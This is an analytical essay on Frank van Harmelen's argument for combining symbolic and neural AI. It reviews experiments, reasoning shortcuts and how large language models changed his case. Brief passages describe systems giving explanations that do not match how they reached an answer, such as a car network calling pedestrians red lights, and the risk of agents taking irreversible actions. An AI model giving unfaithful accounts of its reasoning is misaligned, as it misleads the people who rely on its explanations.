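# Frank van Harmelen's argument for combining symbolic and neural AI

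## Van Harmelen's case against relying on data alone

Frank van Harmelen is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He argues that systems that learn only from data explain their outputs poorly, generalize poorly and are too unreliable to trust. He concludes that AI has to combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, which researchers call neurosymbolic AI.

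He spent most of his career working on explicit representations of knowledge. He helped design OWL, a language for writing down knowledge on the web in a form that computers can reason with. In its profile of him, the research laboratory Sony CSL lists Google, the BBC and Amazon among OWL's users. By February 2017, according to a list of talks at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, he was presenting a new master's course on combining symbolic and statistical AI, under the title "Re-uniting AI". In 2018 he turned his research group towards neurosymbolic AI.

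### Two families of AI

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements or rules and draws conclusions from them. Van Harmelen also calls it "knowledge-driven". In Ammodo's 2023 interview *Frank van Harmelen*, he describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which helped doctors make diagnoses. Programmers entered thousands of decision rules by hand, often with direct help from specialists.

A neural network contains no such rules. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the function on one example after another and shifts the numbers a little each time, so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. This approach is attractive for tasks like translating English into Chinese, which, van Harmelen points out, no set of rules fully describes. A system can instead learn the patterns from enough English texts and their Chinese translations.

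In *Learning and reasoning*, van Harmelen's Learning & Reasoning group explains the contrast using chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined a fast search through possible moves with extensive human chess knowledge that its makers had encoded for judging positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go player Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, also searched through moves, but it had no hand-written knowledge. It learned from human games and then from games against copies of itself. The group writes that the available human knowledge of Go was too limited for Deep Blue's method to work. But AlphaGo needed a great many games, which are easy to generate in Go and have no equivalent in most other fields, and it stored what it learned in millions of numbers that nobody can read as advice about Go.

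Much of van Harmelen's work concerns knowledge graphs, which are networks of named things and the relations between them. In *Combining learning and reasoning*, a keynote at the French EGC conference in Metz, van Harmelen (2019) built one up in four steps. The first is to give everything a name, and the second is to link the names by relations. The third is to make every name a web address, so that people on different sites can make statements about the same thing. The fourth is to add semantics, which he describes as "predictable inference". If one site lists aspirin as a painkiller and another lists painkillers as drugs, every computer that follows the agreed rules will conclude that aspirin is a drug. He estimated that there were 45 to 100 billion such facts and rules.

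Van Harmelen and his colleague Annette ten Teije also formally stated the difference between reasoning and learning. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction and induction. Deduction derives a particular conclusion φ from a general theory T, written T ⊢ φ. Induction starts from particular observations φ1, …, φn and finds a theory T such that T ⊢ φi for every one of them.

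If theory T is "the bakery never opens on Mondays", deduction yields "the bakery will not open next Monday", which must be true if T is. Someone who walks past on three Mondays, finds the door locked each time and concludes T is using induction. But "the bakery never opens at all" entails the same three observations, so the walker would need to check on another day, such as Tuesday, to tell the two theories apart. A Tuesday observation would be out-of-distribution data, meaning an input unlike those the walker learned from. Someone who knows how shops work would reject the second theory without that observation. Van Harmelen wants background knowledge to play this role in a learning system, where it consists of what people already know about a subject and can give to the system in explicit form.

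The definitions do not separate the families cleanly, because some systems learn, by induction, rules that a person can read. Van Harmelen and ten Teije therefore also distinguish between two kinds of representation. One uses symbols that refer to things in the world and has a structure that mirrors the world. The other is a numerical function fitted to data. They admit that they found no "crisp distinction" between data and symbols, but this matters little for the argument about neural networks, since most deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) clearly uses the numerical kind.

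### Where each family fails

At the core of the 2019 keynote, Van Harmelen compares symbolic and neural AI on four points. He labels the neural column "connectionist", an older word for neural networks.

| | Symbolic AI | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of construction | Human effort | Data hunger |
| Scaling | Mixed; worse with more data | Mixed; worse with less data |
| Explanation | Good | Poor |
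| Generalization | Performance cliff | Performance cliff |

Symbolic knowledge takes human effort because somebody has to write it down and keep it current. Van Harmelen's slide on this point lists "40 years of effort" and 10,000 updates a year. Neural networks instead need large amounts of data, and the slides give examples of 10 million training samples and 4.8 million training games. In *Symbolic & Sub-Symbolic AI*, the slides for a later talk in Vienna, van Harmelen contrasts a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" with a "data acquisition bottleneck".

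A reasoning program has trouble scaling because it has to consider combinations of statements, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten statements that may each be true or false allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. A learning system has trouble with small amounts of data, because with few examples it cannot tell a pattern from a coincidence. According to the Vienna slides, however, knowledge graphs with ten billion relations between a billion things already support efficient querying and reasoning in industry. How well a symbolic system scales depends on how complicated its rules are.

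A symbolic system can explain its conclusion by listing the rules and facts that led to it. Van Harmelen told Ammodo that if you ask AlphaGo why it made a move, you get an incomprehensible list of numbers.

A "performance cliff" is a sudden drop in quality at the edge of what a system can handle. A symbolic system reaches that edge when its rules run out, and a neural network reaches it when an input differs too much from its training examples. The network may give no sign that this has happened. Van Harmelen's example is an image classifier that mistook a crown for a shower cap with 99.7% certainty. The two cells have the same wording in 2019, but the Vienna slides use "brittleness" for one and "out-of-distribution data" for the other.

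Only the row on explanation gives one side a clear advantage. In the other three, both sides have weaknesses, though different ones. These weaknesses are complementary only if each side also has a strength that makes up for what the other lacks. Van Harmelen makes this part of the argument in *Interview with Frank van Harmelen on the Future of Generative AI* (Fill, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026). He says it annoys him when a machine-learning colleague turns a doctor away for having too little data, because he thinks the colleague has "the wrong algorithm". People do not need a million pictures to recognize a zebra, because they bring background knowledge to the task, and he concludes that injecting such knowledge into learning algorithms would let them learn from less data. The zebra example supports this less than it seems to, because a child who learns "zebra" from one picture has already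 spent years looking at horses and stripes. The child's speed may come from that earlier learning as much as from anything the child could state as a fact.

In their 2019 paper, van Harmelen and ten Teije give a longer list of problems with learning systems. These systems need very large training sets. A network that does well on one task often does very badly on another, even a closely related one. Inputs that look alike can produce quite different outputs, which lets an attacker fool the system. A network's outputs are hard to explain as a chain of reasons that a person could follow. Networks also depend on their training data alone, without expert knowledge of the subject or general principles such as causality.

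Symbolic systems have three listed weaknesses. Their all-or-nothing rules handle exceptions and noisy data poorly. Collecting knowledge from experts is expensive and error-prone, which keeps the systems narrow. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, which limits both how much a system can know and how many steps ahead it can reason.

Van Harmelen and ten Teije openly take most of these criticisms of learning from earlier work. They draw on *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, and on the introduction to a 2016 paper by Marta Garnelo, Kai Arulkumaran and Murray Shanahan. The criticisms therefore concern the neural networks of those years. Van Harmelen and ten Teije's own contribution in the paper is a catalogue of design patterns for combined systems.

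### A field without a theory

Van Harmelen was also critical of the researchers who agreed with him. He wrote the preface to a 2022 collection on neurosymbolic AI, which Hitzler (2022) quotes at length in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. In the preface, van Harmelen describes AI as two tribes, almost two religions, whose members did not read each other's books or attend each other's meetings for decades. He also divides the field's history into three waves, the first driven by knowledge, the second by data, and the current third combining the two.

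Van Harmelen complains that third-wave researchers build systems without knowing when they work. They agree that AI should be neither purely knowledge-driven nor purely data-driven, but on little else. They propose new architectures and algorithms without stating which question each one is meant to answer. He traces this to the parent fields. Knowledge representation, the study of how to write knowledge down for computers, has strong theory but never settled on shared tests. Machine learning has shared tests, but its classical theory no longer explains why deep learning succeeds. He wants a theory that predicts what a combined system can and cannot do, and he calls his own catalogue of patterns "highly incomplete, and entirely informal". He also doubts one of his working assumptions, loose coupling, under which separate learning and reasoning parts pass results to each other. He writes that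 a tighter merger may turn out to be the way forward.

Several claims from his talks appear in this preface as open questions about whether knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learning system needs, make the system easier to explain, or help it generalize beyond its training set. In the abstract of his talk released as a podcast, *Systems that learn and reason*, van Harmelen (2024) presents all three as the way forward.

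That talk was released on 1 April 2024 but is older. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn and Intel tech leaders on the state of AI*, an article by the managing director of the Connected Data World conference, announced it as a keynote for the 2021 edition, which The Graph Lounge's *Connected Data World 2021* lists for 1 to 3 December 2021. So the confident version dates from about a year before ChatGPT, close in time to the doubtful one. The difference is probably due to the audience, since the conference drew people who use knowledge graphs at work and the preface addressed researchers.

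Part of the gap he complained of has since begun to close. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) starts from the observation that the field still has no generally accepted formal definition, and proposes one. Take every possible state of affairs ω. A logical function l(ω) records whether ω obeys the rules, in the simplest case with a 1 or a 0. A belief function b(ω) gives ω a weight, which a neural network can supply. Neurosymbolic inference multiplies the two and adds up the results:

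∑ l(ω) · b(ω), or an integral where the states form a continuum.

Suppose the rule is "never prescribe this drug in pregnancy", and a network that reads a patient's file assigns a probability of 0.1 to pregnancy and, independently, 0.8 to the file containing a prescription for the drug. The four possible cases are both (0.08), pregnancy alone (0.02), the drug alone (0.72) and neither (0.18). The rule excludes only the first, so the probability that the file complies with the rule is the sum of the other three, 0.92. Researchers can use a shared definition like this to describe very different systems in one notation, but it doesn't let them predict when adding a rule will save data, which is the sort of prediction van Harmelen was asking for.

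### Whether the weaknesses cancel out

Van Harmelen argues that symbolic and neural systems have different weaknesses, so a combination should do better than either alone. In his Vienna slides, he calls this the "working hypothesis" of neurosymbolic AI. Hitzler, who edited the 2022 collection, likewise writes of a hope, with some evidence by then, for "a bit of a best-of-two-worlds scenario".

Even if every cell of the table is right, the conclusion does not follow, because the performance of a combined system depends on how its parts are connected, which the table doesn't show. Suppose a network reads a medical file correctly 95% of the time and passes its reading to a rule base that covers 90% of cases. If the errors are independent and both parts have to succeed, the system gives a properly derived answer in about 86% of cases, which is lower than either figure. If the same parts are connected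 so that the rules catch some of the network's misreadings, the system can do better than the network alone.

Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomic Networks* that systems built from separate neural and symbolic modules "retain the fundamental weaknesses of each component". They say the neural part may remain opaque and unreliable, and the symbolic part may still need people to write its knowledge by hand. They raise this objection to motivate their own proposal, a single representation that either a neural or a symbolic method can learn. Their experiments compare those two methods on image collections and do not test whether modular systems inherit these weaknesses, so the objection rests on reasoning, as van Harmelen's argument does.

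The effort of building these systems gives the objection some support. In his 2019 slides, van Harmelen lists several methods that learn from symbols or produce them, and notes that all of them need knowledge engineering, the skilled work of putting knowledge into explicit form. A combined system may therefore need both experts and data. VentureBeat quotes his reply that very large knowledge graphs already exist, so "it is no longer necessary to learn what we already know". This is a good answer only for subjects that an existing graph covers well.

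Combined systems keep only part of the advantage in explanation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a combined system can show how it got from its symbols to its conclusion, but not how the network arrived at the symbols. In their example, a driving system must stop both for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the action is the same, the network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights without ever causing a wrong decision in training. When the system stops for a pedestrian, its explanation, "I stopped because the light was red", would follow logically from its symbols but be false. If the same network is moved into an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance no longer stops for pedestrians. This weakness arises only when the two families are combined, because the network's "red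 light" symbol can cover things that the people who wrote the rules didn't mean by it.

Scaling can also get worse. In the pregnancy example, two statements produced four cases, and each further statement doubles the number. Marra and colleagues note that exact calculation of this kind is #P-hard, so no generally fast method is known. They warn against concluding that symbolic methods cannot scale, since approximations are often good enough. But an approximation loses some of the exactness that made the symbolic part attractive.

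Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, one of the best-known researchers in the field, accepts most of this. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), he said that combining logic, probability and neural networks should bring their strengths, but that "you also inherit their weaknesses". When Demers asked whether neurosymbolic AI might lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of symbolic reasoning, De Raedt agreed that it might. He proposes building specific solutions for specific cases, because the full combination requires a lot of computation, while a narrower design, such as one that a student of his had just presented, can be very efficient. He also expects engineering to help, as it did for neural networks, which became popular only after years of work on running them on graphics processors and on tools such as TensorFlow.

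This reply is sensible, but it replaces the general claim that combinations beat their parts with a weaker one, that some combinations do so for some tasks. Only experiments can show which. De Raedt does say that in any good combination, removing the logic should leave an ordinary neural network, and removing the network should leave ordinary logic. He told Demers that many existing systems fail this test because one of the two gets lost and "everything becomes neural, or everything becomes logical".

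## What experiments with combined systems show

The design patterns that van Harmelen and ten Teije catalogued in 2019 are diagrams of how the parts of a combined system can be connected. An oval stands for a program and a box for what goes into it or comes out. A box holds either data, such as pixels, or symbols, such as labels and relations. An oval either learns or reasons. One of their patterns looks like this:

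data → learning → symbols → reasoning → symbols

They put AlphaGo here, because its trained networks supply judgements about the board to a conventional search program.

They checked the patterns against more than 50 papers from the previous decade and could fit every system into them. The check shows that the notation covers the field, but it doesn't rank the designs. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021), which they both co-wrote, extended the set to more than 15 patterns and used it to describe two real projects, one that matches CVs to vacancies and one that chooses actions for a robot.

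Knowledge can enter a combined system while a network trains, between two of the system's parts, in the data it learns from, or after it makes a prediction. Van Harmelen's talks include an example of each, and all but the last have published performance measurements.

### A rule in the training loss

In his Vienna slides, van Harmelen shows an object that could be a cushion or a flower. Background knowledge lists cushions among the parts of a chair, so if the object is on a chair, "cushion" is a much likelier label. He mentions the "semantic loss function" on the same slide as another case of this idea. A loss function measures the error that training reduces, usually by comparing the output with the right answer. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) added a term that measures how far the output is from satisfying a constraint,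 or rule it must obey.

Suppose the network gives each of several statements a probability pᵢ. To find the probability P(x) of one combination x of true and false statements, multiply pᵢ for every true statement and 1 − pᵢ for every false one. The semantic loss of a constraint α is then, up to a constant factor,

L(α, p) = −log ∑ P(x), summed over every x that satisfies α.

Take a picture with three possible labels, exactly one of which must be true, and a network that gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

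- only the first is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028

The total is 0.514, and the loss, which is its negative natural logarithm, is about 0.67. If the network's probabilities shift to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the total rises to about 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.20. Calculating the loss doesn't require the right label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. But the loss would be just as low if the 0.9 went to a wrong label. The constraint pushes the network to favour one label strongly, and the network needs labelled examples to learn which one is right.

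Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing all but 100 of the training labels. Adding the semantic loss raised an ordinary network's accuracy on the test digits from 78.5% to 98.4%, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures from 69.5% to 86.7%. With all the labels, the benefit disappeared, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly already obeys the constraint on that data.

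These results fit van Harmelen's claim that knowledge can make up for missing examples. However, most of the gain on MNIST did not depend on logic. Xu and colleagues also tried an older extra term that rewards confident predictions and contains no rule. Accuracy with that term reached 96.3%, about nine-tenths of the way to the full improvement. They reply that nobody has a straightforward way to extend the older term to more complicated constraints.

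They tried two such constraints. In one task, a network received a four-by-four grid with some links missing and had to mark the links on the shortest route between two points. The ordinary network got 86% of the individual links right, but only 7% of its outputs formed a valid route. With the semantic loss, 70% were valid, and the share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%. In the other task, a network had to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. The semantic loss raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%, and of completely correct ones from 1% to 14%.

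The gains are large, but 30% of the routes and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. A conventional route-finding program would solve the grid task without errors. Xu and colleagues deliberately used simple networks and difficult constraints to make the effect of the extra term visible, so their figures are weak evidence of how a serious competitor would do.

### Symbols in the middle

Van Harmelen's second example is adding two handwritten digits. A single network could learn to map the pixels of both pictures directly to one of the 19 possible sums. A combined system instead uses a network to turn each picture into a symbol for its digit, then applies the ordinary rule of addition. Van Bekkum and colleagues describe the combined system as much more robust. If the handwriting changes, the rule of addition still holds and only the network that reads the digits needs new training.

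The training examples give only the sum, so the network has to work out the digits from it. Suppose the network reads the first picture as 3 with probability 0.9 or 8 with probability 0.1, and the second as 5 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2. Only 3 + 5 makes 8, so the sum is 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other possible sums are 9 (0.18), 13 (0.08) and 14 (0.02). If the correct sum is 8, training raises the probability of reading the first picture as 3 and the second as 5, so the network gradually learns to read digits that nobody has labelled.

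An untrained digit-recognition network assigns some probability to all ten digits, so an exact calculation has to include every pair of numbers that gives the correct sum. Six pairs of digits add up to 13, and 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. Each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by about ten. For two 15-digit numbers, the calculation has to go through around 10¹⁵ pairs for every training example.

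*A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022), which van Harmelen and ten Teije co-wrote, replaces the exact calculation with an estimate by a second neural network. To train this network, a program makes up probabilities for the digits, draws digits from them and adds those digits. The network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities, one digit of the answer at a time. Because the sums come from the rule of addition, the program can generate as many examples as needed. The digit reader then learns from real pictures, using the second network's estimates.

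With only 2,000 training sums, the system got about 76% of 15-digit additions right. That is close to the best one could expect, because an answer is normally right only if the system reads all thirty digits correctly, which would happen 74% of the time at 99% accuracy per digit. Van Krieken and colleagues write that competing systems had not gone beyond four digits, but their own results include an exception. Embed2Sym also handled 15 digits, though its accuracy averaged 60% and varied widely from run to run.

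The 76% accuracy comes from reading the digits and then adding them with the exact rule. When the second network predicted the sum by itself, accuracy was only 55% to 62%. Its learned copy of the rule was good enough to train the digit-reading network but less accurate than the rule itself, which supports keeping explicit knowledge in the finished system.

A-NeSI did less well on other tasks. It judged whether nine-by-nine grids of handwritten digits were valid Sudokus with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft, it found the easiest path in 17% of cases, or 68% with another training technique added, while an existing method with a different set-up reached 94%. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a thesis, lists A-NeSI's need for a prior as a significant limitation. The prior is the distribution from which the program draws its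 made-up probabilities. When van Krieken and colleagues left it out, accuracy on 15-digit sums fell to 0.03%.

### Medical knowledge in the data

The medical example comes closest to the uses van Harmelen has in mind. In his 2019 slides, he describes an attempt to learn the early symptoms of colorectal cancer from general practitioners' records. According to the slide, the raw data gave "no meaningful signal", while data abstracted with a knowledge graph gave "significant results". Abstraction here means replacing specific entries with more general ones, such as "aspirin" with "painkiller".

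For this design, van Harmelen and ten Teije cite *Predictive modeling of colorectal cancer using a dedicated pre-processing pipeline* (Kop, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2016), which ten Teije co-wrote. The study used the records of more than 260,000 patients, about 0.5% of whom had colorectal cancer. According to *Using machine learning for predicting cervical cancer from Swedish electronic health records*, the team took six months of diagnosis codes, drug codes and laboratory values for each patient and searched them for events that occur together or in a certain order.

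Kop and colleagues measured their models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their best model using predictors from earlier medical research scored 0.864, and their best data-driven model, which relied less on existing medical hypotheses, scored 0.891. The difference is statistically significant, but it is between two ways of choosing predictors, which is not the comparison on the slide.

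The words "no meaningful signal" are also hard to reconcile with how well very simple models do. *Utilizing uncoded consultation notes from electronic medical records for predictive modeling* (Hoogendoorn, Szolovits and colleagues, 2016), a related study with three of the same authors, reported an AUC of 0.831 from age and gender alone. Matching doctors' notes to a medical ontology, a formal vocabulary of medical concepts, raised it to 0.870. Van Harmelen may have meant the narrower claim that the raw codes added nothing to age and gender, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out. They do suggest that medical knowledge somewhat improved an already usable prediction, a less dramatic result than the one on the slide.

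Even that gain may be fragile. For *Predicting Cancer with Deep Learning*, a student paper at the Vrije Universiteit, van Kasteren (2018) built extra features from general-practice records around Utrecht, partly following Kop and colleagues. One step classified each laboratory value as "too low", "normal" or "too high". The extra features did not improve his predictions. This is weak evidence against the gain, because he had only about 600 cancer cases and his networks were hard to tune.

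Later studies on real records have combined known predictors with learned ones in other ways. Luik, Abu-Hanna and van Weert used data on 60,641 patients in *Early detection of colorectal cancer by leveraging Dutch primary care consultation notes*. Their model combining known predictors with the free text of doctors' notes reached an AUC of 0.823, significantly better than a model using either alone. In *Early prediction of colorectal adenoma risk*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained on 92,681 hospital cases and used a language model to extract meaning from the records. None of these models reasons with explicit rules, so they support the use of medical knowledge more than neurosymbolic AI as such.

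### Knowledge after the prediction

Van Harmelen's slides return to the crown that a classifier labelled "shower cap" with 99.7% certainty, this time to show how knowledge can correct the error. If the picture also shows a queen, and a knowledge graph contains the relation "queen wears crown", a reasoning step can change the label to "crown", with the relation as justification. Van Harmelen presents this as robustness to out-of-distribution data. The slides give only this example and do not report how often such corrections succeed or how often they replace a correct label with a wrong one.

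If the classifier gives the remaining 0.3% to "crown", it rates "shower cap" about 332 times as likely. A system that weighs both sources of evidence would reverse that decision only if the background knowledge made a crown more than 332 times as likely as a shower cap on a queen's head. The relation "queen wears crown" contains no such number. A system could instead let the graph overrule the network, but it would then mislabel a queen who really is wearing a shower cap. The system also has to recognize the queen without relying on the crown.

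Van Bekkum and colleagues stress that a justification constructed after the fact has nothing to do with the network's inner workings. "Queens wear crowns" may be a good reason to accept the label "crown", but it doesn't explain why the network classified the object as a shower cap.

### What a rule can guarantee

Van Harmelen's Vienna slides also list "guaranteed safe" among the benefits of neurosymbolic AI. Whether a system is guaranteed safe depends on where its safety rules are applied. Van Harmelen, ten Teije and Cogan Shimizu explain this with a self-driving car in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a report edited by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The car has to decide whether to stop, and it must never violate certain safety conditions. Putting these conditions into the training loss makes violations less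 likely but still possible. Adding a final reasoning layer that checks every decision can rule them out.

The earlier experiments support both parts of this. Xu and colleagues added their rule to the loss, but 30% of the routes still broke it. Van Krieken and colleagues built a version of A-NeSI with a checking step. When the system explains a sum of 13, this step assigns zero probability to first digits from 0 to 3, since no second digit could complete the sum. In that task, the version with this guarantee was about as accurate as the others.

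On the road, however, such a guarantee covers only what the reasoning layer receives. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the car drives on without breaking its rules. The rules also have to be right. A car that must always stop at a red light will stay there even when a police officer waves it through. The reasoning layer removes one source of accidents, but engineers still have to measure the others by testing.

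### Right answers from wrong symbols

Some recognition errors do not show up in ordinary tests. Researchers call it a "reasoning shortcut" when a system reaches right answers through wrong symbols, as the driving network did when it reported pedestrians as red lights. Van Krieken and colleagues explain the cause using digit addition. If the pictures show 5 and 8, the correct sum is 13, but 4 and 9 also add up to 13, and nothing in the training example distinguishes the two readings.

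If every training example consists of one 3 and one 5, a network that reads each 3 as 2 and each 5 as 6 still gives the right sum, 8, every time. The error shows up only when the network is given two 3s and answers 4 instead of 6. A reasoning layer would not catch it, because 2 + 2 is 4. Training on pairs of equal digits as well prevents this. If two 3s must add up to 6, and the network reads both the same way, it has to read each one as 3. The usual digit task uses all ten digits and so includes such pairs.

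This makes digit addition an unusually favourable test. Its rule is complete and always true, the digits can be inferred from the sums, and a program can easily generate more examples. A general practitioner's records have none of these properties. At a second Dagstuhl seminar, in November 2025, 23 researchers discussed how to move the field to practical applications. In the seminar report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen conclude that the field's reliance on synthetic problems such as digit addition and Sudoku "fails to capture real-world complexity". One working group warned against benchmarks that favour neurosymbolic methods without reflecting what an application requires.

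The participants planned tests that would use incomplete sets of rules and measure correct reasoning and broken rules as well as accuracy. A group that included van Harmelen also asked for small data sets and out-of-distribution inputs, the conditions under which he expects knowledge to help most. Maarten Stol of the company BrainCreators proposed programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty, because a change in difficulty can reverse the ranking of the best systems.

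Thanapalasingam and colleagues also report a result from robotics, where encoding constraints in a system that generates behaviour raised its success rate from 20% to 40%. They do not name the task, so the doubling is hard to interpret. The robotics group added that selecting the constraints a system is most likely to break works better than imposing every possible one, and suggested that a system might learn from data which constraints those are.

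## How large language models changed his argument

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Van Harmelen told Ammodo in September 2023 that he had stopped predicting the future in November 2022, and he repeated this in an interview that Fill and colleagues published in February 2026. He was surprised by how well the result worked, but not by the method, since researchers had known the underlying design since 2017 and the main step was to add computing power and data.

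In his 2019 table, van Harmelen counted the need for huge amounts of data against neural networks. A few companies were able to meet that need, and the resulting models had abilities nobody had deliberately programmed.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Van Harmelen does not always follow his rule about predictions. In the 2026 interview he expects symbolic AI to be part of the next improvements, and he hopes that in five years people will laugh at the idea of filling Arizona with server farms. But he no longer lists things that neural networks will never do. He keeps Google's Gemini permanently open in a browser tab. He warns young researchers against "GPT-bashing", in which colleagues swap examples of stupid answers, and complains that some papers in his field ignore everything that has happened in the last few years.

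He also changed his mind about conversation. In 2023 he told Ammodo that the unspoken rules of conversation, such as letting the other person finish, come naturally to people but are hard for computers. In a 2025 podcast he proposed using LLMs for the conversation at both ends of a system, with other kinds of AI in the middle. A doctor could ask a question in ordinary Dutch, and an LLM could turn it into a formal query. A reasoning program could answer the query from a knowledge graph, and the LLM could put the answer back into Dutch.

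His reasons for wanting symbolic AI stayed the same. In 2026 he named explainability, safety and learning from fewer examples. He gave a talk six months after ChatGPT's release, and its abstract, University of Trento's *AI systems that learn and reason* (2023), still starts from the "complementary strengths and weaknesses" of the two families of AI. The abstract of his March 2026 keynote, in ICAART's *Keynote Lectures*, does not mention LLMs. In it he repeats his older complaints about learning systems and adds that they are not designed for online learning (learning continuously as new data arrive).

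LLMs have weakened van Harmelen's argument from small data more than his argument from explanation. The argument from explanation largely still holds, because the reasons an LLM gives for its answer are also generated text and need not describe how it computed the answer. On small data, a working group notes in the July 2025 seminar report by Hitzler and colleagues that developers routinely train LLMs on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then adjust them with only thousands of labelled examples. Somebody with 200 patient records can therefore start from a model already trained on a great deal of medical text. That text supplies some of the knowledge that van Harmelen wanted a knowledge graph to provide. His argument is stronger for knowledge that few people have written about, such as how one factory's machines fail.

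His claim about generalization has become more careful. In September 2025, he and his colleague Filip Ilievski led a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with 25 experts in AI and cognitive science, according to the news page of his Learning & Reasoning Lab. *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* compares what the two fields mean by generalization, how people and machines achieve it, and how researchers test it. People typically generalize by forming abstract concepts, while symbolic systems apply a rule to a new case. Machine-learning researchers usually ask whether a system still works on data from a new source.

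The paper is a perspective piece and reports no new experiment. It is about people and machines working together, where a difference between them can matter as much as a weakness in either. A radiologist and a neural network may make equally few mistakes on scans, but if they make them on different scans, the radiologist needs to know which ones to check.

### Language models and world models

Van Harmelen gave his most direct answer to LLMs in his Vienna talk. The workshop programme, IWM's *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, lists it for Thursday 28 November, and IWM's *Event Registration* (2024) supplies the year. On his slides, van Harmelen first sets out the position he opposes: LLMs are the new paradigm, they need no symbols, and so AI can remain purely neural. His reply has four steps:

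1. LLMs are models of language and not of the world.
2. Thinking works by creating, storing and manipulating internal representations of the world. He borrows this "representational hypothesis" from cognitive science.
3. AI systems will therefore need world models, meaning internal representations of how things are and behave.
4. Those world models will be partly neural and partly symbolic.

The first step fails to distinguish the task developers train a network on from what the network learns in order to do it. For example, a network might have to predict the next word of "Anna put the key in the blue box. Ben moved it to the red box. The key is now in the…". A network that keeps track of the key will do this better than one that has only learned which words often occur together. Training on text can therefore reward a network for representing the world, but only experiments can show whether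 the network does represent it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of each square from the first one's internal activity, which it did with few errors. When they changed that activity as if a disc had been flipped, the first network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

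Othello is a simple game, but *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Gurnee and Tegmark, reports something similar in real LLMs. They could read the approximate coordinates of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The networks almost always proposed a possible turn, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced a few detours, many routes failed to reach the destination by a valid path.

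So the first step is false as a general statement. The evidence fits a milder version, that a network can learn a world model from sequences of words or moves, but the model can have gaps that ordinary tests miss. All these networks were much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed. The taxi study does show the advantage of a symbolic map, provided somebody has one. If a street closes, somebody can delete one link from the map, and a route-finding program will find a way round if one exists.

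The later steps have a different problem because the representational hypothesis concerns minds and does not specify what the representations are made of. The Othello network's internal representation of the board, for example, is entirely neural. Even if every AI system needs a world model, it does not follow that part of the model must be symbolic. To argue for symbols, van Harmelen has to rely on his older reasons, that people can inspect an explicit model, correct it and hold it to rules. These are good reasons to want symbols in a system that people have to trust, but they do not show that a machine needs symbols to reason about the world.

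Mixed world models exist. At the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, reported by Thanapalasingam and colleagues, Agnese Chiatti of the Polytechnic University of Milan gave the example of robots' semantic maps, which combine the output of neural and symbolic parts. A network might locate a red cylinder on the wall, while the symbolic part records that it is a fire extinguisher and must stay within reach.

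### Probability and unreliability

In 2023 van Harmelen told Ammodo that ChatGPT only answered questions and took no initiative. By 2026 companies were selling agents, systems that act by themselves, for instance by sending emails or transferring money. He told Fill and colleagues that agents excite him as a scientist, because they can learn from the consequences of their actions, but scare him as a citizen. He considers the technology "inherently unreliable because of the probabilistic nature of the algorithms" and calls it irresponsible to let agents take actions that may be irreversible.

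Van Harmelen had explained to Ammodo how an LLM uses probability to choose words. After "The farmer lives on the…", it gives "yard" a high probability and "flat" a low one. It then picks the next word at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers.

Choosing words at random is not what makes an LLM's answers wrong. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the likeliest word, but an LLM that has learned something false will then repeat the same mistake every time. A rule base is also deterministic, and if someone types the wrong dose into it, it will be wrong for every patient.

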